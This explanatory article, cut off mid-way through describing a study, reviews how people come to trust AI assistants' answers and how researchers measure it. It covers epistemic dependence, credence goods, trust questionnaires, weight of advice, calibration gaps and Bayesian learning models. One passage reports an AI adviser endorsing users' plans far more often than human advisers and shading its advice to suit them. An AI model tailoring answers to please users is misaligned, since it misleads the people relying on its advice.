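# Trust in AI answers: how repeated use builds it, and whether approval is evidence of truth

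## What it means to trust an answer you cannot check yourself

Trust in AI answers is the expectation that an AI assistant's answers are good enough to rely on without checking each one. Psychologists study how this expectation forms as people ask the same system many questions. Economists and philosophers approach it through older problems, such as paying for a repair one cannot judge or taking a doctor's word. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026. Many people ask such assistants about things they cannot settle themselves. In a poll by the American health-policy organisation KFF, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

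Suppose a woman who looks after her elderly father asks an AI assistant one question a week, sometimes about his medicines and symptoms and sometimes about the lease on his flat. After a year she has 52 answers and has found out whether four of them were right. A pharmacist confirmed that two of her father's tablets clash. A blood test showed low iron, as the assistant had suggested. The landlord's own lawyer read the deposit clause the way the assistant had. A nurse told her that the assistant's advice on a missed dose was wrong. She tends to count a fifth answer as a success, because the assistant put a rash down to a new soap and the rash faded within a week. She doesn't know whether the other 47 were right.

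She shows *reliance* when she acts on an answer or adopts it, whatever she feels about its source, while her *trust* is what she expects. She can easily have one without the other. On a Sunday night, with the surgery closed, she may follow advice she has little faith in. She may also feel sure that the assistant has read the lease correctly but still leave the letter to a solicitor because her brother has already hired one.

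*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how often the source is right on the kind of question at hand. Suppose an assistant gets 95 in 100 lease questions right but only 70 in 100 questions about doses. A user who is about 80% confident in every answer is roughly right on average, but too wary about leases and too trusting about doses. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong answers, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right ones. Good calibration doesn't eliminate either. Someone who knows that the lease answers are right 95% of the time and accepts them all unchecked will still accept five wrong ones in a hundred. That may be sensible, depending on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort checking takes.

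*Feedback* here means information from outside the conversation that shows whether an answer was correct, such as the nurse's correction. Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not provide feedback. Neither does the faded rash, which might have faded whatever its cause. The assistant's *track record* is its past answers together with whether each was correct. It has given this woman 52 answers, and she knows only that three were right and one was wrong. She knows about these four because a pharmacist, a laboratory, a lawyer or a nurse happened to look at the same questions, so they are not a random sample, and she cannot tell whether they were easier or harder than the rest.

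Her situation is probably closer to normal use than most laboratory set-ups are. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants learned the correct answers to the questions they had taken advice on. The paper acknowledges that such prompt and unambiguous feedback "may be the exception rather than the rule". With financial, dietary or career advice, the outcome may arrive too late for anyone to learn much from it. The paper therefore includes a second experiment without feedback.

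*Approval* is any favourable judgment of an answer, such as a thumbs-up, an upvote or a preference for it over another answer. People usually give it early. The woman gave the advice on the missed dose a thumbs-up within a minute because it was clear and calmed her down, but the advice was wrong. She was just as sincere when she gave a thumbs-down to a correct answer that her father had no claim against his landlord.

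Surveys record a lot of approval but very little feedback on whether the answers were right. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reported for the Pew Research Center that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. One would expect this result if the answers were accurate, but it might also occur if they were mediocre and users could not tell.

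A second survey gives some reason to take the less flattering reading seriously. The polling firm Talker Research ran it for MD Live, which sells online consultations with doctors and so has an interest in the result. According to Independent en Español's *¿Qué le preguntan los estadounidenses a la IA sobre su salud?*, people who use AI for health questions ask nine a week on average. Of the AI users, 63% had followed health advice from an AI system without first confirming it with a professional. 59% had noticed that the information did not fully fit their situation, and 49% had acted before they found this out. Another 53% had reworded a health question because they did not like the first answer, which shows disapproval but not that they had checked the answer's accuracy. These are people's recollections, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the order of events is still informative,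 because people relied on the advice first and gave feedback later, if at all.

### Taking other people's word

People trusted answers they could not check long before AI. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) opened *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was of a certain named kind. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) estimates that just getting through a brief, non-technical summary of human knowledge in one language would take 143 years at 40 hours a week.

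*Epistemic dependence* means having to base one's beliefs on what others know. Hardwig described it as a layman having good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe some proposition. The layman may never have carried out the inquiry that supports the proposition, and he may be unable to carry it out, assess the expert's evidence, or even understand it. Hardwig held that the layman's belief can still be rational. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each of them would hold a smaller share of the evidence.

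Experts also rely on one another for answers they cannot check. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. The teams spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimentalists could not have done the theoretical work that the result might call for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

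Hardwig added a stranger claim, that B's reasons are evidence only about A and not for *p*. The case for *p*, he argued, is no stronger after B discovers that A has evidence than it was before. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, read him as making the layman's reliance "blind". Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, proposed keeping B's dependence on A but dropping the claim that B has no evidence for *p*. This seems easier to defend, because a report from a source that is usually right ought to raise anyone's confidence in what it reports. On either view, the woman with the 52 answers has to reason about the source, because she can reason about the rash only poorly or not at all.

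Hardwig doubted that a layman can tell a good source from a bad one. A layman who suspects his doctor of incompetence would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. He could ask other doctors, but then he would be relying on them too. Where the best experts disagree, Hardwig granted, the layman has no method for deciding whether to believe a disputed claim. Hardwig did allow some grounds for refusing to defer, such as suspecting that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laymen than to other experts, who can test the argument themselves and need not care as much about the motives behind it.

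It is unclear how far Hardwig's account applies to AI assistants. In that account, a person believes an expert because the expert has done the necessary inquiry, and every chain of authority has to end with someone who holds the evidence. Writing in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Robin Hill asked whether the testifier behind a chatbot's answer is the program or the many people whose writing went into it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from the dependence Hardwig describes and ask what could justify trust when AI agents rely on other AI agents. They want such systems to show competence that others can verify, to be open to refutation, and to behave with something like intellectual virtue.

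A person asking an AI can observe little of that. Hardwig's doctor at least has a licence and colleagues who might notice his mistakes, and a patient can ask other people about him. The woman in the example has mostly her own experience of earlier answers to go on, so her trust depends heavily on the four outcomes she knows.

### Goods that hide their quality

How much she can learn from experience depends on what she is asking about, and economists have a useful classification for this. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase, from experience qualities, which the buyer learns only afterwards. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, gave the style of a dress as an example of the first and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal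 Amount of Fraud*, added the *credence good*, a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

Car repair is the standard case, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes the problem. The customer can see whether the car now runs, but if it does, she cannot tell whether it needed the new engine she paid for or a small adjustment. A seller can therefore provide more than she needs, or do the small job and charge for the large one. He can also do too little, though she may notice that if the fault persists. The paper mentions a survey for the US Department of Transportation that classed more than half of car repairs as unnecessary. It also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The Swiss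 figure suggests overtreatment but does not prove it, since doctors' families may differ from other people in more than their knowledge of surgery.

AI answers fall all along this range. Code is near the easy end because a user can run it before depending on it and often see whether it works, though a program that runs today may still mishandle a case nobody tried. A restaurant tip is an experience good, which the user can judge after one dinner. A diagnosis is mostly a credence good. The father's rash went away and the car ran again, but neither event shows whether the expert had found the cause. A biopsy or a second doctor may still settle a diagnosis later. A judgment on why a war broke out is even harder to check, because nothing that happens to the user will show it to be wrong, and historians may go on disagreeing about it.

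Where an answer falls on this range also depends on who is asking. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with medical training may be able to judge a proposed treatment for himself. Similarly, a programmer can read code that a beginner can only run.

The analogy is imperfect because the credence-goods literature is largely about fraud, in which the seller knows what the customer needs and exploits her ignorance. With an AI assistant, plain error is at least as large a worry, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer explicitly set aside the problem of experts who differ in their ability to diagnose. Some of the old remedies still have counterparts. Drivers are advised to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk so that they can inspect it. A link to the statute behind a legal answer serves much the same purpose for a user who can read a statute.

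Nelson's account of how buyers discipline sellers applies less well here. He argued that buyers' main control over experience goods is whether they buy the brand again. This works for tuna because the person who eats it finds out whether it was any good. When OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users, CTV News quoted the company as saying, "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply." Repeat use is decent evidence of quality for restaurant tips, but for diagnoses it shows that people are content, and they may be content for reasons unrelated to whether the answers are right. TecnoAndroid's *Chatbot AI e salute* reports Pew's figures that 28% of Americans use chatbots for health information partly because they are fast, and 22% partly because they are free.

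Two questions remain. The first is whether repeated use brings people's trust into line with how often a source is right, or only makes that trust firmer. The second is whether users, individually or in large numbers, approve of true answers more often than false ones, and by enough for their approval to count as evidence.

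## How trust in AI answers is measured

To find out whether repeated use brings people's trust into line with a source's accuracy, researchers first have to measure trust. They can ask people how much they trust a system, or observe whether people take its advice. They can also compare the answers people accepted with the correct answers, which requires an answer key.

### What people say

Most researchers measure trust in AI with a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject do so. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the most popular questionnaire for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, long before ChatGPT. They presented it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and a journal version followed in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from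 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Many researchers reverse the scores on the five distrust statements and average all 12 into a single score.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 1,485 US residents, who each watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one behaving well and the other badly. The average trust score for the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it made mistakes, so the questionnaire detects gross failure. But any viewer could spot mistakes like "50 is bigger than 5000". The result doesn't show how people would score a chatbot that misreads leases, since most of them would not notice the errors.

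The same experiment casts doubt on combining trust and distrust into a single average. Jian and colleagues had treated distrust as the opposite of trust because the two correlated almost perfectly in their data, at about −0.95. A single dimension fitted the 2025 data badly, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still not well on every index. A person can apparently find a system dependable and still be wary of it.

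There are other reasons to be cautious about the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. Its developers tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how, according to *Trust in Automation* (HRI Scale Database, 2025). *Positive bias in the Trust in Automated Systems Survey* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the questionnaire skews answers toward the positive end, so a score slightly above the midpoint may not mean that people lean toward trust.

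McGrath and colleagues, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), cut the questionnaire to three items so that researchers can repeat it during a task with little interruption. They also checked whether scores on the full version predict what people intend to do. In two studies of 270 people each, a model that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to follow the system. However, the participants had only read a description of an AI system before reporting both their trust and their intentions, and none of them had to act on a recommendation.

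Opinion polls have a similar limit, because they can't show whether people's trust in AI is deserved. A large national poll reaches a wider range of people than a laboratory does, and repeating a question each year can show whether stated trust is rising and among whom. But two respondents who both trust AI "a fair amount" may be using different assistants, one for recipes and the other for drug doses, and the pollster doesn't know which answers were right. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but doesn't solve this problem. Similarly, the Pew finding that nearly all users of health chatbots call the information helpful doesn't show whether the information was correct.

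### What people do

The standard way to observe reliance is the *judge-advisor* experiment. The participant, or judge, answers a question alone, sees advice from a person or a machine, and then gives a final answer. The researcher compares the two answers to see how far the advice moved the judge.

For numerical questions, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

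Suppose a participant estimates that two cities are 400 km apart, sees the AI's answer of 600 km, and changes her estimate to 480 km. Her weight of advice is (480 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.4, meaning she moved 40% of the way to the AI's answer. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The formula fails when the advice matches her first answer, because the denominator is zero. She may have become much more confident, but the formula can't measure that.

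*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

Whether 40% is too little depends on how accurate the judge and the AI are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the most accurate blend gives the advice a weight equal to the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. That weight is 50% when they are equally accurate. If the judge's typical error is 20 km and the AI's is 10 km, it is 400 / (400 + 100), or 80%. A weight of 40% would then be far too low, but it would be too high if the AI were inaccurate enough.

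An average weight can also hide very different kinds of behaviour. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each then saw either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio, generated by GPT-4 models in 2024, and could revise their own. On average, the gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. But about a fifth of participants changed nothing, while those who revised mostly moved toward the advice and went about halfway. The advice changed how much risk people took but produced no detectable improvement in returns relative to that risk.

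On yes-or-no questions, people can't move partway toward the AI's answer, so researchers use the *switch rate*. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines it as how often users adopt the AI's decision when their first decision disagrees with it. If they disagree on 30 questions and the user switches on 12, the switch rate is 40%. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), where people made a decision before and after talking to an AI, between 38% and 44% switched from approval to rejection, depending on the version of the AI. Neither the switch rate nor the weight of advice measures whether people were right to change their answers.

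### Whether reliance fits accuracy

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, and two users, Ana and Ben, each accept 90 of its answers. Ana accepts all 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Ben accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Over-reliance rate (wrong answers accepted) | 10 of 20 = 50% | 18 of 20 = 90% |
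| Under-reliance rate (right answers rejected) | 0 of 80 = 0% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| Accepted answers that were right | 80 of 90 = 89% | 72 of 90 = 80% |

Suppose Ana and Ben each see 100 AI answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and each accepts 90. Ben accepts 72 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. He could do as well by rejecting one answer in ten at random, so he shows no sign of telling right answers from wrong. Ana shows some sign of it, because all 10 answers she rejects are wrong, though she still accepts the other 10 wrong answers. A researcher who recorded only how many answers each person accepted would see no difference between them. Ana accepts 50% of the wrong answers and Ben accepts 90%, but dividing their wrong acceptances by all 100 answers would give 10% and 18%, which look much less alarming.

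Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, screened 729 search results and found only 22 studies that measured this kind of fit objectively. They describe the field's measures as fragmented. One complication is that Ben may have reached some of those wrong answers himself before he saw the AI's. Accepting them counts as over-reliance in the table, even though the AI didn't mislead him. Some researchers therefore use the first answer from the judge-advisor design. They count how often users who started out wrong took the correction when the AI was right, and how often users who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

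Researchers can measure all of these rates only if the AI makes mistakes during the test. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a participant who answers 20 questions has a 36% chance of seeing no errors (0.95 to the power of 20), and most participants who do see errors will see only one or two. Researchers therefore deliberately include errors, either by inventing wrong advice or by picking cases the AI really got wrong.

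In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) takes the cases where the AI is wrong and compares people's accuracy before and after they see its advice. If people get 60% of these cases right alone and 40% after seeing the advice, their error rate has risen from 40% to 60%. The 20 extra points came with the advice, and the first 40 were there already because the questions were hard. Liu reanalysed public datasets and found that wrong advice lowered people's accuracy both in judging art and in dermatology. In the art data, the people who held up best against wrong advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. A test needs correct advice as well as planted errors, because someone who ignored the AI altogether would get top marks on a test with only errors.

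Planting errors in AI answers changes what a study tests. Participants who see many obvious mistakes may become warier than they would be outside the study, and errors researchers invent may be easier or harder to spot than an AI's own.

### Confidence in each answer

Acceptance is a crude measure of trust because a user may accept one answer with near certainty and another with little confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) instead had 301 participants estimate the probability that an AI's answer was correct. Each participant saw 40 questions with the AI's answers and explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The study was published in Nature Machine Intelligence (UC Irvine, 2025).

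The researchers also measured each model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer or, for trivia, to the statement that its answer was true. Users never saw this number. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the model's confidence and the users' confidence in the same answers. To measure it, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of correct answers, and averaged the differences. This average error was much larger for users than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, users' errors were mostly overestimates of the models' accuracy.

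The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the models and their users separate right answers from wrong ones. Each side's score is the chance that it gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while users scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The two gaps can differ in size. Someone who gives 80% confidence to every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration on average but scores 0.5 on discrimination. Ben is roughly in this situation.

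Longer explanations made users more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across the three models, users scored 0.54 on discrimination with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to be meaningful. Users responded sensibly to words of doubt. When the researchers kept only the trials in which the wording matched the model's confidence, with doubtful wording for low-confidence answers, both gaps narrowed.

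Better judgment of the model's answers didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change their accuracy. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but rarely knew a better one. They agreed with the model in 82% of responses, but nobody recorded what they would have answered alone, so that figure doesn't show how often the model's answer changed theirs.

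These models are old, and the researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, which probably made users' overconfidence look worse than it would in ordinary use. The length effect is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because the researchers spread the explanation styles evenly across them.

### The skin-lesion study

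In the preregistered study *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 lay people in the UK each assessed an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw the image, a melanoma score, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100.

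The researchers randomly varied which of five introductions and which of five sets of 15 cases participants saw. The barest introduction gave no examples, while the fullest gave examples and warned that blurring or rotating a photo could change the AI's prediction. Each set of cases included at least one false alarm and one missed melanoma. Everyone received £7.20, and the 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy could earn another £1.50. This bonus sensibly rewarded accurate estimates rather than high or low trust.

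On average, participants rated their trust at 70 out of 100 and the AI's accuracy at 72. They hardly distinguished between the questions, since the three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. Oddly, people who received the warning trusted the predictions about six points more than those who got the most basic introduction. The warning also affected how well people's ratings matched the AI's performance, but only on some of the accuracy benchmarks.

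The set of cases explained around 31% of the variation in how far people's trust lay from the AI's actual performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality, but the 31% figure somewhat overstates how much they noticed. Even if everyone had answered 70 regardless of what they saw, the distance would have differed between sets, because the AI did better on some than on others. The raw ratings are a fairer measure. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in those, which suggests that participants noticed some difference in quality, but not much.

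The study found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is only weak evidence that calibration did not improve, because the researchers could not reliably fit their model of calibration over time. Participants also never learned which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. All the measures were ratings, so the study does not show whether anyone would have skipped a doctor's appointment because of an AI prediction.

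### Why the measures disagree

People can rely on AI for reasons other than trust, so their behaviour may not match how much they trust it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics but relied on it heavily. The paper attributes their reliance to social factors, including barriers to approaching human experts. These students would appear sceptical in a questionnaire but trusting in a log of their behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, concludes that a trust score alone cannot show that someone has good judgment.

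People can also report more trust in one adviser than another without a clear difference in what they then do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with an AI, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser as far more trustworthy than the human one, by nearly one standard deviation. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

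The extra trust in the AI may still have had an effect. When they named a sum, the AI and the human advisers both suggested about £36 on average, so participants who trusted the AI more had no particular reason to give a different amount. The AI also endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Weight of advice and switch rate measure how much advice changes a decision, so they miss trust in advice that agrees with what someone already planned.

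Measures of trust can also disagree because they are taken at different times. In the skin-lesion study, the set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in case-by-case trust but only 0.2% of the variation in a general trust questionnaire at the end. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that the quality of the predictions made no difference. Liu's reanalysis of a chess experiment shows that timing also matters when trust is measured through behaviour. When the AI's advice got worse, players' performance dropped sharply, then partly recovered within ten trials. A single test just after the change would make players look much more gullible than one slightly later.

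### What laboratory tests miss

The judge-advisor design may reduce the over-reliance it is meant to measure, because participants answer before they see the advice. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to an answer first. At home, few people write down a diagnosis before asking for one. But most experiments also show the advice whether or not participants want it, which may increase over-reliance. Liu cites a 2025 study in which people who had requested an AI's help were less easily misled than those who got it unasked. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

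Laboratory participants also can't do much of what a careful user would do. Steyvers and colleagues told people in the trivia experiment not to look anything up, which was necessary for the measurement but removed the most obvious defence against a wrong answer. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, who may have had little knowledge to check an answer against. Some experiments withhold the correct answers, including one in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, but a half-hour session is too short to show much about habits that form over a year.

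Showing every participant the same fixed answer also simplifies real use, because an assistant's advice depends on the conversation. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In live conversations it recommended much less, apparently because it was accommodating the user. An experiment that showed everyone the model's answer to the direct question would have tested advice that users seldom receive.

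## How trust rises and falls when users find out who was right

A nurse told the woman with the 52 answers that the assistant had been wrong about the missed dose. We can use Bayesian counting to work out how far her trust should have fallen, by adding up right and wrong answers to find the level of trust the evidence supports. To estimate how far it was likely to fall, psychologists more often use error-driven learning, in which each surprise shifts trust by a fraction of the surprise's size.

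### Counting right and wrong answers

A Bayesian user starts with a *prior*, the belief she holds before seeing any answers. For a source that is either right or wrong, the usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution. It amounts to having already seen *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones. After *s* more right answers and *f* more wrong ones, she should expect this accuracy:

expected accuracy = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

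A user who starts with a Beta(8, 2) prior expects an answer to be right with probability 8/10, or 0.80. Ten right answers in a row raise this to 18/20, or 0.90. A single error then lowers it to 18/21, or about 0.857, and she needs nine more right answers to get back to 0.90.

So even an impartial counter loses trust faster than she gains it. When her trust was at 0.90, an eleventh right answer would have raised it by only half a percentage point, while the error lowered it by more than four. She already expected a right answer, so she would have learned little from another one. At 0.50, a right answer and an error would have changed her trust by the same amount.

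The larger the sum of *a* and *b*, the less each known outcome changes her estimate. With Beta(80, 20) she would also start at 0.80, but one early error would lower that only to 0.79, compared with 0.73 under Beta(8, 2). If the woman with the 52 answers began at Beta(8, 2), the three right answers and one wrong answer she knows about would leave her at 11/14, or 0.79, almost where she started a year earlier. This calculation assumes that the four known answers resemble the rest and that the assistant is as good with medicines as with leases.

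### Learning from surprise

The standard rule for error-driven learning is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which dates from a 1972 theory of Pavlovian conditioning:

new trust = old trust + rate × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the learning rate can be higher for errors. Suppose a user's trust is 0.90 when she sees an error, and she learns from errors at a rate of 0.3. Her trust falls to 0.90 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.90), or 0.63. If she learns from right answers at a rate of 0.1, she needs 13 of them in a row for her trust to recover. If both rates were 0.1, her trust would have fallen only to 0.81, and she would have needed seven right answers in a row.

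These rates are illustrative. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), which models trust between parties that both cooperate and compete, gives the same two rates as typical values, but these are assumptions, not estimates from data on people using AI.

Bayesian counting fits the same formula if the rate shrinks with experience. At Beta(18, 2), the rate for the next answer is 1/21, or about 0.05, and it keeps falling. A constant rate gives older answers less and less weight, which suits an assistant whose developer keeps changing it but wastes evidence about one that stays the same.

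Unequal learning rates do more lasting damage. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and a user has a learning rate of 0.1 for right answers and 0.3 for errors. Her trust will fluctuate around an average of 0.75, however long she uses the assistant. If people learned this way, even perfect feedback would never calibrate their trust.

### Learning to read an AI's confidence

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right in each of 50 trials. Participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was. They found out immediately whether their judgment was correct, and earned a cent if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

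The AI was right half the time in every condition, but its confidence meant different things:

| AI's confidence | Sign of a right answer | Judgments correct, trials 1–10 | Judgments correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above about 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below about 50% | 42% | 69% |

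People can evidently learn to discount an AI that overstates its confidence. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

Li and Steyvers described this learning with a model in log odds. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. The model is:

log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of the AI's stated confidence

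Here *b* is the user's baseline trust and *w* is her sensitivity to the AI's confidence. A Rescorla-Wagner rule adjusts both after each trial. The average participant began with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, so she gave the AI a 65% chance of being right when it reported 50% confidence and an 89% chance when it reported 90%. With the learning rates fitted to the overconfident condition, one wrong answer given at 90% confidence would lower those estimates to about 55% and 82%.

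With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after errors (a fitted rate of 0.46) than after right answers (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed more slowly after errors (0.14) than after right answers (0.51). The rates were closer to equal in the other two conditions. These results don't support a fixed tendency to react more strongly to errors. Participants seem to have learned most from whichever outcome revealed more about the AI's bias. The model matched 75% of individual decisions, so the exact rates are less certain than the reversal between the overconfident and underconfident AIs.

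Participants learned less well when the AI's confidence was reversed. In that condition, 44% failed to exceed 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Their sensitivity to the AI's confidence had dropped to about zero, which suggests that they learned to ignore it but not to interpret it in reverse.

Few real assistants are more accurate when they sound less sure, so that failure may matter little in practice. The other conditions are a bigger worry because they were so favourable. Participants saw about 25 errors in nine minutes, whereas an assistant that is right 95% of the time would make only two or three errors in 50 answers. The confidence scores were also so informative that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

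### One assistant, three tasks

People also use one assistant for many kinds of questions. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 US adults work through ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

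A Bayesian benchmark depends on how firmly each person holds their prior belief, so before each task the researchers asked participants what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who says 80% now, 82% after a right answer and 73% after a wrong one has a prior like Beta(8, 2), and the counting formula then determines every later update. On average, participants updated in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required.

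That average describes few actual responses. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not change from one trial to the next. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as Bayesian updating would require. Selecting only the reports that changed necessarily raises this figure, so it doesn't prove that people are good Bayesians whenever they pay attention. But the results do suggest that the typical user leaves her estimate alone most of the time and occasionally makes a substantial correction.

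A user who leaves the slider alone may still have changed her belief a little each time. With a Beta(8, 2) prior, she should raise her estimate by only two points after a right answer, and she may not bother to move the slider for so small a change. But the people who never moved it in 30 trials ended each task an average of about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 for everyone else.

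Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues treated a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict, because all three tasks involved the same assistant, and poor grammar checking could be a good reason to expect poor travel plans from it.

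The 3 points are also probably not all carry-over. An optimist will give high numbers at the end of one task and at the start of the next, whatever she has seen in between. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, the 3 points shrank to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. But each person changed tasks only twice, so that check could easily miss a real effect.

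The AI's scripted accuracy gives a cleaner estimate, because the order of the tasks was random. Ten extra points of accuracy in one task raised the opening belief in the next by 0.9 points, so that belief would be about five points higher after the 90% task than after the 30% task. General attitudes seem to matter at least as much. Each one-point increase in willingness to trust automation, on a five-point scale, went with an opening belief 8 points higher.

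A 10-point increase in these beliefs raised users' odds of handing the question to the AI by roughly 20%, while greater confidence in their own ability lowered those odds.

### When an error comes, and how serious it is

In Bayesian counting, the order of the answers does not affect the user's final level of trust. A user who starts at Beta(8, 2), an average of 0.80, and sees 13 right answers and one wrong one ends at 0.875 wherever the error falls. Under error-driven learning, with a rate of 0.1 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one, a user who starts at 0.80 and sees the same 14 answers ends at 0.89 if the error comes first and 0.66 if it comes last.

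In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 participants took the role of either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. They watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI made either no mistakes or one, on the first image, the last or a random one. Every mistake was a false alarm that other people had rated beforehand as severe or not severe. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

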